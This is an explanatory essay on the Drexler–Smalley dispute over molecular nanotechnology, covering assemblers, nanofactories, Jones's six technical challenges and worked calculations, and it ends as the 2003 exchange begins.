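# What the molecular nanotechnology debate teaches about arguing over speculative technologies

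## What was molecular nanotechnology, and what was the dispute about?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build objects by guiding molecules into place with machines far smaller than a living cell. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in a journal article in 1981 and brought it to the public in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. He expected it to transform manufacturing, medicine and computing, but warned that it could be catastrophically dangerous. For about twenty years, scientists, engineers and officials argued over whether such machines, which nobody has ever built, could exist and whether anyone should worry about them.

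The word "nanotechnology" on its own covers much more than this. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the United States government programme that funds nanoscale research, uses it for the study and control of matter at sizes between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, the width of a handful of atoms. This definition includes coatings, fine particles and carbon nanotubes, which have little to do with molecular machines that build things. Drexler later renamed his own proposal "molecular manufacturing", and later still "atomically precise manufacturing", to distinguish it from this other work.

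### A machine that builds to instructions

Living cells already contain molecular machines of roughly the kind Drexler had in mind. These machines, called ribosomes, build proteins. A ribosome moves along a strand of RNA, a working copy of a gene, three chemical letters at a time. Each group of three letters specifies an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, which the ribosome adds to the end of a growing chain. The same ribosome makes a different protein when it is given a different strand. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call the ribosome the best-known biological example of such machinery.

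Drexler's *assembler* would do something similar with a much wider range of materials. Chemists ordinarily mix substances in a liquid and rely on heat to knock the molecules together in the right orientation. An assembler would carry a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on the workpiece and hold it there until a bond formed. Freitas and Merkle compare the device to an industrial robot. This kind of chemistry, in which a mechanical device brings the reacting molecules together, is called *mechanosynthesis*.

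The ribosome was also Drexler's best evidence. If physics ruled out programmable machines at this scale, there would be no cells. In *The future of nanotechnology*, a 2004 *Physics World* article, Richard Jones, a British physicist and one of Drexler's better-informed critics, called biology Drexler's most compelling argument. Drexler (1981) had matched each part of a machine shop to a molecular counterpart in *Molecular engineering*: collagen for cables, the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail for an electric motor, and the genetic system for the stored program.

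But the ribosome is soft and relies on the constant jostling of the water around it. The machines Drexler eventually wanted were stiff and dry, with parts of diamond-like carbon. Cells prove that some molecular machinery is possible, but not that this kind is. Drexler argued that the absence of such machines in nature was not evidence against them, because evolution produces only what it can reach in small steps, and the same reasoning would have ruled out the wheel. That is a fair answer, but someone still has to show that the stiff machines would work.

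### People and dates

Three people come up repeatedly. Drexler had ties to several laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took a doctorate there in 1991 and co-founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that tries to prepare society for advanced technologies. Richard Smalley was a chemist at Rice University in Houston who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. He campaigned for a national programme of nanoscale research and became the best-known opponent of the assembler, although he credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, took a position between them. He wrote a book and a blog, both called *Soft Machines*, arguing that people could build working nanoscale machines but would do better to copy the methods of cells than to scale down those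 of conventional engineering.

The main events were these:

- 1959: The physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk in California on manipulating matter at very small scales, which appeared in print as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). Many people call it the origin of nanotechnology; Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks how much influence it really had.
- 1981: Drexler published *Molecular engineering* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He proposed that engineers design proteins, make simple molecular machines from them, and use those to build better ones.
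- 1986: *Engines of Creation* described assemblers to a general audience, with both their promise and their dangers.
- 1992: Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis and contained the detailed physics and a design for a factory.
- 2001: The United States launched the NNI as a multi-billion-dollar programme. Drexler's version of nanotechnology had no place in it.
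- 2001 to 2003: Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Drexler answered in open letters, and the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between them in December 2003.
- 2004: The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, dismissed molecular manufacturing in a few paragraphs of a long report on nanotechnology.
- 2006: A committee of the US National Research Council, reviewing the NNI at the request of Congress, neither endorsed nor refuted Drexler's calculations. It recommended paying for experiments.
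- 2015: A survey for philanthropists, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, found no scientific consensus on whether the technology was possible even in principle.

### Small mobile assemblers and fixed factories

Drexler changed his design between 1986 and 1992, and a good deal of the later confusion comes from this.

Any version of molecular nanotechnology has to handle a vast number of atoms, about 5 × 10²⁵ for a kilogram of carbon. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler aimed at devices that could each perform somewhat more than a million operations a second. At a million operations a second and one atom per operation, a single device would need more than a trillion years to process the kilogram. A useful system therefore needs an enormous number of devices working at once, and the only cheap way anyone has suggested to get that many is to have the machines make more machines.

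In 1986 Drexler imagined *replicating assemblers*, tiny mobile devices that would each build things, including copies of themselves. The *grey goo* scenario, in which self-copying machines consume the living world to make more of themselves, is based on this idea.

By 1992 Drexler had moved to what he later called a *nanofactory*, a fixed installation that could sit on a desk. In Freitas and Merkle's summary, small organic molecules enter in solution, and a sorting mechanism picks them out and turns them the right way round. Mill-like machines then join them into small parts, and manipulator arms join the small parts into larger ones. The process has ten stages, each with bigger machines than the last, and produces an object of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. None of the molecular machines inside roams or copies itself. Drexler came to regard the earlier design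 as an engineering mistake, and wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines".

The proposal no longer included free-living replicators, but it still included self-copying. A nanofactory could make the parts for another nanofactory, and Drexler listed in *Nanosystems* a production system that could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The remaining worry is what people would do with a factory that can multiply that fast and make almost any product, including weapons.

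Drexler also narrowed his claim about what the machines could make. In his 1986 book, he wrote that assemblers would "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", though he noted some exceptions. In an interview with GiveWell decades later, he said that atomically precise manufacturing did not include a universal assembler, and that he was more confident in his later analysis than in the earlier one.

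Critics and defenders therefore often had different machines in mind. Smalley was still asking about a "self-replicating nanobot" in 2003, eleven years after *Nanosystems*. GiveWell's staff thought the Royal Society's criticisms were also aimed at the earlier concept, and could not tell whether they applied to the later one. Drexler has blamed popular culture and a misreading of his first book for much of this confusion. That seems only partly fair, because he introduced the public to small replicators in that book and corrected the picture in *Nanosystems*, a volume dense with mathematics that fewer people read.

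### Three questions

The disputants argued about at least three things, often in the same breath. They are easier to follow separately.

*Does physics permit the device?* A device is *feasible in principle* if known physical law allows it, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. Feynman claimed only this for his subject. He contrasted it with anti-gravity, which would be possible only if the laws of physics turned out to be different from what we think. Drexler used the term *exploratory engineering* for working out, from known physics, what a machine could do before anyone can build it. Smalley thought physics ruled out assemblers. In the mid-2000s, Jones wrote in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that he found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and no obvious breach of physical law. But he also found that many vital components were still "black boxes",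 parts with a stated function and no worked-out design. The lack of obvious errors is therefore weaker support for feasibility than it may sound, because a flaw could lie in a part that has not been specified.

*Is there a development pathway that takes a reasonable amount of effort?* A *development pathway* is a sequence of buildable steps from present tools to the proposed device. Feynman suggested working downwards by building mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, using them to build hands a quarter the size of those, and so on. Six rounds of this would shrink a one-metre lathe to about a quarter of a millimetre, which is still far larger than a molecule. Even the supporters of molecular nanotechnology disagreed about the route. Drexler proposed working upwards from proteins, while his allies Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle preferred to go straight to mechanosynthesis with diamond.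 The effort required matters because a device that people could build with unlimited effort may lose to some easier way of getting the same benefit. Jones also made this argument in *Soft Machines*, saying that the strength of diamond is not much of an advantage in computing, energy and medicine, where he expected nanotechnology to matter most.

*When would it arrive, and how dangerous would it be?* The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small advocacy group, thought a working fabricator plausible within a decade. Jones thought that timetable highly implausible even if all the underlying science had been in hand, which it was not. The people GiveWell interviewed in 2015 disagreed in much the same way. Drexler and the Center's co-founder Chris Phoenix said it might take a decade with heavy investment and agreement on a pathway, while the other three expected it to take longer. On danger,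 GiveWell's staff were more concerned about cheap new weapons and the arms races they might start than about runaway replicators. Jones did not share much of that concern because he could think of more frightening weapons that were closer to being available.

Knowing that physics allows a machine tells us little about how or when anyone could build it, or whether it would be worth making. Take a diamond gear a few nanometres across. Diamond is stable, and no known law forbids that arrangement of carbon atoms. But making the gear requires a tool that can place carbon with atomic precision, and the obvious tool is another machine of the same kind. Drexler proposed starting with protein machines, which work in water, and using them to build a second generation from harder materials, which could work dry and at extreme temperatures. In 1981 he gave reasons for thinking that each step resembled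 something nature or industry had already done, though he added that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort involved. More than thirty years later, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014*, Jones considered it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, but also impossible to rule out the transition on specific technical grounds.

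Both main antagonists slid between these questions. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) prints their letters in full. Smalley ended by taking Drexler's lack of a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work, but the lack of a known pathway does not show that physics rules the idea out. Drexler argued in the opposite direction, from "elementary physical principles" to the claim that a country which failed to develop the technology would in effect be disarming itself. That follows only if some rival can find a pathway and afford it.

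### Why people compare it with superintelligence

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. People fear that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended and be impossible to stop, or that the people who controlled it could overpower everyone else. In a 1986 passage that Baum quotes, Drexler named self-copying assemblers and "thinking machines" together as "basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Warnings about both technologies came decades before there was any machine to test, so people had to argue from general principles. A person can believe that either technology is possible and have no idea how or when it will come. Smalley complained that frightening speculation would erode public support for his field, and people make similar complaints in arguments about AI. One large difference is that hundreds of millions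 of people already use some kind of AI, while nobody has ever had even a bad assembler to experiment with.

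## How far can calculation show that an unbuilt machine would work?

Since nobody had an assembler to test, Drexler had to argue from calculation. He called his method exploratory engineering and used the rocket as a precedent. In the early twentieth century no workshop could make a large space vehicle, but physicists understood rocket propulsion and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure fairly well. In a passage in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler wrote that engineers who studied the matter were confident, on this basis, that multistage rockets could reach orbit. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had done the early sums by 1903. A review of Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* on the website Fourmilab points out that Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance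 system. He had shown only that no physical law ruled them out and that known materials would do.

### Drexler's rules

Drexler gave three rules for exploratory engineering in *Radical Abundance* (reproduced in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*). They are to explore kinds of system that current tools cannot build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer. The last rule includes leaving room for error. If a prediction might be 10% off for reasons nobody understands, a scientist has a puzzle to solve, but an engineer can "add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on."

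Drexler's own margins were sometimes much larger. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he imagined molecular parts passing through a machine at 10 centimetres a second, spaced a nanometre apart, which allows 100 million reactions a second. He cut this rate a hundredfold, to a million, and still concluded that a metre-sized nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.

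Calculations of this kind give a lower bound. They are meant to show that engineers could do at least this well, whether or not a better design exists. An appendix to *Nanosystems* on the method treats lower and upper bounds as separate problems.

The method also can't show when the technology would arrive. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, quotes Drexler's description of his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". Hanson accepts the physics, but notes that it is equally consistent with technology growing at today's rate for a few more centuries or growing a tenth as fast for millennia. He complains that Drexler went beyond his own limits, because much of *Radical Abundance* assumes without argument that the technology will arrive suddenly.

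The rocket comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, a margin of safety protects against getting a quantity such as a speed or a load somewhat wrong, but it does not help if the part turns into something else or if nobody can make it. Second, the rocket engineers had aluminium and could weigh a sheet of it and pull it until it broke. Nobody had a diamond gear a few nanometres across, so its properties also had to come from a model. Much of the technical dispute is about Drexler's second rule. He thought current science could answer his questions, while his better critics thought it could not yet answer some of them.

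### The figures in *Nanosystems*

Drexler opened *Nanosystems* with a list of thirteen capabilities that he considered physically possible and practically realisable. GiveWell reprints the list. Apart from the production rates already described, it includes these:

| Claimed capability | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Positioning reactive molecules to about 0.1 nm | Less than the 0.154 nm between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond |
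| Materials with a tensile strength above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | Roughly twenty times that of strong steel wire |
| Electric motors and generators above 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre | A megawatt from each cubic millimetre |
| Cooling a cubic centimetre that gives off 10⁵ watts | The heat of about fifty electric kettles, from a cube smaller than a dice |
| Computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt | In 2015 Drexler put the possible saving in power for the same computation at roughly a millionfold |

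These figures describe separate devices, and engineers could not simply combine them. A cubic centimetre packed with such motors would convert a billion watts. If 1% of that became heat, the motors would produce a hundred times as much heat as Drexler's cooling system could carry away. So even if one motor would work, it may be impossible to run many of them packed together.

### How much would a molecular arm shake?

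The first figure in the table is the easiest to check. Everything above absolute zero shakes, including an arm that holds a reactive molecule over a workpiece. If the arm swings too far sideways at the wrong moment, the molecule bonds to the wrong atom. We can use textbook physics to work out whether this rules out the device.

Treat the arm as a spring. Its stiffness, kₛ, is the sideways force on the tip divided by the distance the tip moves, in newtons per metre. A tip that is a distance x off target stores an energy of ½kₛx². Heat keeps the average of this energy at ½kT for each direction of motion, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the typical displacement:

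σ = √(kT/kₛ)

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, kT/kₛ is 4.14 × 10⁻²² square metres, and its square root, σ, is about 0.02 nanometres. The displacements follow a bell curve, and 0.1 nanometres is 4.9σ, so the chance that the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off in either direction along one axis is roughly one in a million.

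An arm ten times softer, at 1 newton per metre, has a σ of about 0.064 nanometres. A miss of 0.1 nanometres is then only 1.55 times σ, and the chance of a miss is about one in eight. An arm of 20 newtons per metre would miss about four times in a trillion. Small changes in stiffness have an enormous effect on the error rate, which is why Drexler wanted to use diamond.

The standard formula for a bending beam suggests that 10 newtons per metre is a reasonable stiffness to require. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 16 nanometres thick, fixed at one end, has about that stiffness. It would contain about 3.5 million atoms, close to the 4 million that Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, gives for the arm in Drexler's design. A protein rod of the same size would be a few hundred times softer, and heat would move its tip by about 0.4 nanometres, more than twice the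 length of a carbon bond. Drexler acknowledged to Open Philanthropy that the protein-like machines he wanted to start with could not place small molecules accurately, because heat would shake them too much.

So jitter alone does not rule out an assembler, which removes an objection that would otherwise look fatal. But the calculation assumes that someone can make the stiff arm, that its atoms stay where the designer put them and that its base holds still. The limit of 0.1 nanometres is also a stand-in, since the distance that counts as a miss depends on the reaction. And at an error rate of one in a million, a device that performs a million operations a second would misplace something about once a second.

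### Jones's six challenges

Jones made the most useful list of doubts at the end of 2005, after a public debate in Nottingham. He had grown impatient with both sides. Many opponents thought the proposal too obviously flawed to argue about seriously, while supporters answered criticism by saying that nobody had found an error in *Nanosystems*. His *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, published on Soft Machines, named six weak points and suggested research on each.

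**Would the parts keep their shape?** Designers drew their gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is bent too far. Real surfaces often break this rule because their atoms shift into new arrangements (*surface reconstruction*), and some small diamond clusters form a graphite-like coating. Machine parts a few nanometres across are especially prone to such changes because so many of their atoms lie at the surface and many of the designs have strained bonds.

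A part does not have to be in its most stable form to be useful. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because the barrier to changing is so high. Jones therefore asked for quantum-mechanical calculations of the stability of actual machine parts, followed by simulations in which the parts could react. His readers soon pointed to one such calculation. Freitas, Merkle and researchers at the company Zyvex had used more than 10,000 hours of computing to show that a tool could reliably place pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface at room temperature. Jones welcomed the work but said that it tested a single building step, not whether a finished gear and all the half-built stages on the way to it would be stable. He was right, and stability is the most serious of his six points because almost every other part of the design depends on it.

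**Would a whole machine hold its tolerances?** Jones accepted Drexler's method for calculating jitter and the result that an arm's tip could stay within an atom's width of its target. He called this precision necessary but perhaps not sufficient. In simulations by Nanorex, a company that made design software for molecular machines, the parts wobbled visibly even though the software held the structures at fixed points, whereas real mountings would also wobble.

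If the workpiece in the sum above sits on a mount as stiff as the arm, 10 newtons per metre, the two jitters combine and the chance of a miss rises from about one in a million to about one in two thousand. A designer could make both parts stiffer, but a complex mechanism has many parts in a row, and each adds some give. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, thinks *Nanosystems* had already dealt rigorously with the worries about positional uncertainty in Jones's book. That seems right for a single positioning arm, but Jones was now asking for a simulation of a complicated machine with everything shaking, including its supports, and the calculations for the arm do not supply one.

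Very small mechanical devices often fail because their surfaces rub and stick. Supporters expected atomically smooth, perfectly clean surfaces to avoid the problem, and Jones agreed that clean diamond should have very low friction by everyday standards. But he reported that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were "much too low" where he could compare them with detailed molecular simulations. Drexler's machines would have huge internal surfaces and run at very high power, so even modest friction might overheat them.

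One of the supporters who replied to Jones suggested running the machines slower and cooler, which is a reasonable partial answer. If drag rises in proportion to speed, halving the speed cuts the heating to a quarter but the output only to half. Drexler's hundredfold allowance leaves room for slower operation. Friction is therefore more likely to rule out the spectacular figures in the table than to prevent any machine from working.

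Drexler's claims about power density rested on an electrostatic motor, which Jones described as a Van de Graaff generator run backwards. He thought it ingenious, but *Nanosystems* gave only an outline. Nobody had specified the materials, and metals would have their own surface stability problems. The design also needs electrons to jump between parts that don't touch. The current across such a gap typically changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres, so even the stiff arm's 0.02-nanometre jitter would change it by around half.

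Jones wanted someone to work out the motor atom by atom and test it. His readers suggested substitutes, such as a simple electrostatic lever, or lasers to supply the energy until a motor was available. If one of those works, the machine doesn't need this motor, although it may not reach the claimed power density. According to Rintamaki, as of 2024 nobody had made a motor by mechanosynthesis, and the molecular motors that chemists had made by ordinary means fell far short of the performance Drexler described.

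**How would raw materials get in without contamination?** The inside of a nanofactory would be full of highly reactive surfaces, and a stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with one and permanently damage the machinery. Drexler therefore specified a sealed interior in which every molecule is under control. But the factory has to take in feedstock and release products, and Jones wrote that anyone who has worked with vacuum equipment knows that the connections to the outside cause all the problems. Cells have pumps that select molecules, but these pumps work by flexing, and cells can tolerate the wrong molecule getting through now and then.

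Jones asked for a rigid valve that excludes oxygen and water with 100% efficiency. That is too much to ask. Jones himself told a reader who suggested a perfect filter that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis. It is better to ask how much contamination the factory could tolerate. Another reader proposed a "6 sigma" standard, which engineers usually take to mean 3.4 failures per million. To make a kilogram of product, a factory would have to take in something like 10²⁵ molecules, so at that rate more than 10¹⁹ wrong ones would get through.

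*Nanosystems* describes a better way to remove unwanted molecules, a cascade of sorting stages. If each stage lets through one unwanted molecule in a thousand, nine stages in a row let through one in 10²⁷. But this figure is right only if the stages fail independently, and if an impurity can clog or damage one stage, it can probably do the same to the next.

Jones found both proposed routes to building such machines unconvincing. Freitas's direct route to diamond relied on scanning probe microscopes, which can detect and move single atoms with a sharp tip. Jones thought this interesting science but formidably difficult. Some evidence already supported the first step. In 2003 a Japanese group had used such a microscope to pick single silicon atoms off a surface and put them back, at 78 kelvin, though that is still far from building a gear.

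Jones objected to Drexler's route from soft machines to hard ones because the two kinds need incompatible environments and styles of design. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on this transition, which works backwards in stages from the finished factory to simpler systems in solution. Drexler gave Open Philanthropy a further sketch in 2015. A machine could at first control a molecule's position mechanically and rely on random motion to orient it. Designers could then add more mechanical transport and use less solvent as convenient. He also conceded that he had not written extensively about the transition. The sketch makes the transition look more gradual, but none of the intermediate machines has a detailed design that a sceptic could check.

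Freitas and Merkle's research group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, has kept a list of technical challenges since 2001 and has added to it the concerns of Jones and of Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham. Freitas and Merkle describe the list as long and almost certainly incomplete.

### Why sound parts may not make a sound machine

Someone could read all this and reasonably conclude that each problem looks soluble. It would not follow that the machine probably works.

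Suppose a nanofactory needs ten conditions to hold, such as stable gears, tolerable friction and a working filter. Suppose also that each has a 90% chance of holding and that they are independent, so learning about one doesn't change the odds of the others. The chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the factory probably wouldn't work even though each condition is likely to hold.

These numbers are only illustrative, and this kind of calculation is easy to abuse. If someone divides the same story into twenty steps and still gives each one 90%, the result drops to 12%, though they have learned nothing new. When a step is split in two, each half should get a higher probability than the whole step had, but people often forget to make that adjustment.

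The independence of the assumptions is also doubtful. If the ten assumptions, each 90% likely, are either all true or all false, the machine has a 90% chance of working. If no two can fail together, the ten 10% risks add up to 100% and the machine never works. In general, the chance that the machine works is the chance that the first assumption holds, multiplied by the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on down the list.

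Jones's challenges depend on one another in this way. Friction produces heat, and heat makes surfaces more likely to rearrange. The motor needs both stable materials and low jitter. If diamond parts turn out to be very stable, several of the problems become less serious at once. But 90% confidence in a gear studied on its own, at room temperature, may not apply to the same gear inside a hot factory.

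The calculation also ignores alternative solutions. If each of the ten requirements has two possible solutions, each with an independent 90% chance of working, then each requirement has a 99% chance of being met, and the chance of meeting all ten is about 90%. This is the best reply to the pessimistic calculation, and it fits Drexler's logic. He compared a scientific theory to a claim about every physical system, which one counterexample can disprove, and an engineering design to a claim that some working system exists, which one success can prove. Showing that one motor or gear would fail doesn't disprove the second kind of claim. An online essay, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, draws a similar conclusion from the large number of possible designs, though its author disclaims any expertise in physics.

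But a thousand designs don't provide a thousand independent chances of success if they share a weakness. Suppose one of the ten assumptions, say that stiff surfaces keep their shape, has no substitute, while the other nine have two options each. The chance that at least one design works is then about 82%, and adding more motors or filters can't raise it above 90%, the chance that the one assumption holds. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in the comments on another Soft Machines post that many of the technology's benefits did not require diamond-like materials at all, which would remove a shared weakness if true. A critic there replied that *Nanosystems* did not go into enough detail even on diamond, let alone the alternatives. An alternative that nobody has worked out has some chance of working, but it should be put well below 90%.

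Redundancy inside the machine, by contrast, lets a factory tolerate errors. If the arm that misses once in a million placements builds blocks of 10,000 atoms, one placement per atom, about 1% of the blocks will contain a mistake, and the factory can throw those away. If it builds blocks of 10 million atoms, almost every block will be faulty. Building in small units and checking each one, as one of Jones's readers suggested, could therefore make it possible to use an arm that is too inaccurate to build a large object in one go. This requires a device that can tell good blocks from bad ones, and it doesn't help if all the blocks rearrange themselves after inspection.

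### Does it count in Drexler's favour that nobody refuted him?

GiveWell's staff knew of no generally accepted published proof or refutation of atomically precise manufacturing. The National Research Council's reviewers did not endorse Drexler's calculations, but they identified no specific flaw in them. Supporters often treated the lack of a refutation as strong evidence that the machines were possible. How strong it is depends on how likely critics would have been to find a refutation if the machines were impossible.

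Suppose someone starts at 50% on whether the technology is feasible. If it is feasible, a convincing refutation will almost certainly not appear, so the chance of seeing none might be 95%. If it is unworkable but capable critics have gone through the design in detail, the chance that they missed the fatal flaw might be only 20%. The lack of a refutation then raises the 50% to about 83%. But if few people looked, or if the design was too vague to refute, the chance of seeing no refutation might be 80% even for an impossible machine, and the 50% rises only to about 54%.

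The second case is closer to what happened. The work did get some scrutiny, as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky supervised the thesis behind *Nanosystems*, Drexler's *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). But by Jones's account, many opponents never bothered to make a serious argument, and very few scientists chose to work on the subject. Rintamaki found surprisingly little technical writing on feasibility from recent years, most of it poor, and only a handful of relevant experiments. After working through the early chapters, he concluded that the mathematics seems to hold up well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggested.

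Drexler's logic makes the lack of a refutation even weaker evidence that he is right. If the claim is that some workable design exists, a critic has to rule out every design, including those nobody has drawn. Claims of that form are almost never refuted, even when they are false. The statement that nobody found errors is also not quite accurate, since Jones challenged specific friction estimates, even if correcting them would leave some slower machine possible.

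None of this justifies dismissing the idea. Jones wrote that there was no proof the programme could not work in principle, and one of his readers chided him for sometimes sounding as if his six objections made failure probable. The same reader thought that people making such extraordinary claims had the burden of proving them. A supporter answered that it was unreasonable to expect proof from volunteers working in their spare time. Jones had a practical way to handle both complaints. He said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology, he would recommend rejecting it, but would suggest giving the applicants $2 million for preliminary studies of his six questions and asking them to come back in two years.

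## What did Drexler and Smalley say to each other, and why did it settle nothing?

Jones drew up his challenges two years after the exchange that made the dispute famous. Drexler and Smalley argued about the more basic question of whether a mechanical arm can do precise chemistry at all. Most of their arguments were already in print by the summer of 1990, when the magazine *Whole Earth Review* ran a four-part debate between Drexler and Simson Garfinkel, a science reporter who had studied chemistry at MIT.

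Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990) reported what chemists had told him about Drexler's work. Robert Silby of MIT complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, when they bend and vibrate. Garfinkel added that a lone atom sticks to almost anything it touches, so a robot arm could pick one up but might not have the energy to let go. A fragment of several atoms would be easier to handle, but each protein that carries such fragments in cells fits only one or two kinds, and he doubted that any arm could handle every kind.

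Drexler admitted that he had sometimes "used language that may suggest literal atom-by-atom construction". He meant that an arm would bring reactive groups of atoms into position, and that each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece. The arm would use many specialised tools, which would share a standard handle and arrive on something like a conveyor belt. Garfinkel replied that this only restated the question of how a limited range of tools could build a wide variety of products, if in biology nearly every fragment needs its own protein. Drexler's last answer on this point was that it would happen much as it does in organic chemistry, living things and home workshops.

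Drexler got further with the MIT chemist Rick Danheiser, when they discussed one particular molecule. Danheiser had told Garfinkel that some structures in Drexler's mechanical computer could not exist, including one that contained a notoriously unstable kind of four-atom ring. Drexler answered that such a ring does not fall apart by itself but reacts with another ring when the two meet, and that the machine would hold them apart. He telephoned Danheiser, who by Drexler's account agreed. Drexler's exchange with Smalley included nothing this specific.

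### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In September 2001, Scientific American published Smalley's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never" under the headline.

Smalley included some arithmetic, which the philosopher Otávio Bueno quotes at length in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*. An assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. But if the assembler consisted of a billion atoms and could copy itself, each copy would take one second. After a minute of doubling, about 10¹⁸ assemblers would together produce 50 kilograms a second. Smalley therefore took the self-copying robot as the idea he had to refute.

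Smalley's objection was about the electrons that bond atoms together. The strength of a bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so an arm that inserts one atom also disturbs its neighbours. Smalley inferred that the robot would need another arm to control each of those. The arms would not all fit, because they are made of atoms too and the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across. He called this the *fat fingers* problem. The *sticky fingers* problem, which Garfinkel had raised, was that the atom would bond to the hand and often fail to come off in the right place. Smalley considered both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

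Both phrases had already appeared in a 1997 interview, the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Finney (2001) quoted Smalley's article at length in a mailing-list post, *SciAm*, and remarked that the article held nothing new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

The weak step in Smalley's argument is from the claim that neighbouring atoms affect a reaction to the claim that something must hold each of them. Chemists mix reagents in a flask without holding any atoms. Existing bonds keep most of the atoms in place, and the forces between atoms move the rest. An assembler's arm would have to make the intended reaction much easier than the alternatives, which is hard, but it would not need a finger for every atom.

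Stickiness depends on the reaction. A fragment will stay on the workpiece if it binds more strongly there than to the tool, or if moving the tool can break the tool's bonds to it. S. P. Walch and Ralph Merkle had calculated an example in 1998, which Merkle describes in Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*. The tool brings a reactive carbon atom to a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where it bonds without an energy barrier. The tool then twists through 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon on the surface. This was a calculation of a single step, not an experiment, but if it is right, the sticky fingers problem does not apply to every reaction.

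Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal before the end of 2001. They pointed out that in many reactions one reactant can sit on a surface while a single arm holds the other. They accepted that stickiness would hinder some reactions but denied that it would hinder all of them. Their best argument was the ribosome, which positions and joins molecules without trouble from "fat" or "sticky" fingers. This answers the claim that the problems are fundamental, but leaves open whether a dry, rigid machine could do the same.

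They also objected that Smalley's assembler worked a thousand times faster than the devices in *Nanosystems*. This was true, but on balance it strengthens his argument, because even more of the slower machines would be needed. The runaway copying becomes less dramatic, since sixty doublings would take about 17 hours instead of a minute.

### Was it a straw man?

Drexler heard that Smalley was still talking about fingers at a press conference in 2003. On 16 April he sent Smalley an open letter, copied to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. Assemblers, he wrote, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed "Smalley fingers". He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules rather than manipulating individual atoms.

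The record mostly supports Drexler. Even in *Engines of Creation*, the assembler holds a large molecule and brings a small one up against it, in a passage that Garfinkel quotes. But Drexler had admitted in 1990 that some of his language suggested otherwise, and he kept using it. In *Toward closure*, a second open letter dated 2 July, Drexler (2003) defended "building with atom-by-atom control".

The phrase can mean either that every atom in the product ends up where the designer wanted it or that a machine picks up atoms one at a time. Merkle's carbon tool does the first without the second, because the carbon is part of a larger molecule until the tool lets go. Drexler understood the difference, but people who knew only the slogan could easily miss it. Smalley should have read the technical work before announcing "never" in a magazine, but Drexler had done a good deal to create the picture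 that Smalley attacked.

Drexler also drew too much from Smalley's mistake when he suggested that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might lead an observer to suspect that nobody had found a valid criticism. One critic's bad argument is weak evidence about what other critics could have found.

By July, Smalley had promised a reply but not sent one. Drexler wrote that this "recent silence", together with a statement from earlier in the year, suggested that Smalley had abandoned his 2001 position, but Smalley still held it.

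### Enzymes and water

Smalley's answer appeared in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. The feature, which Baum introduced, reprinted Drexler's April letter, followed by Smalley's reply, Drexler's response and Smalley's closing letter.

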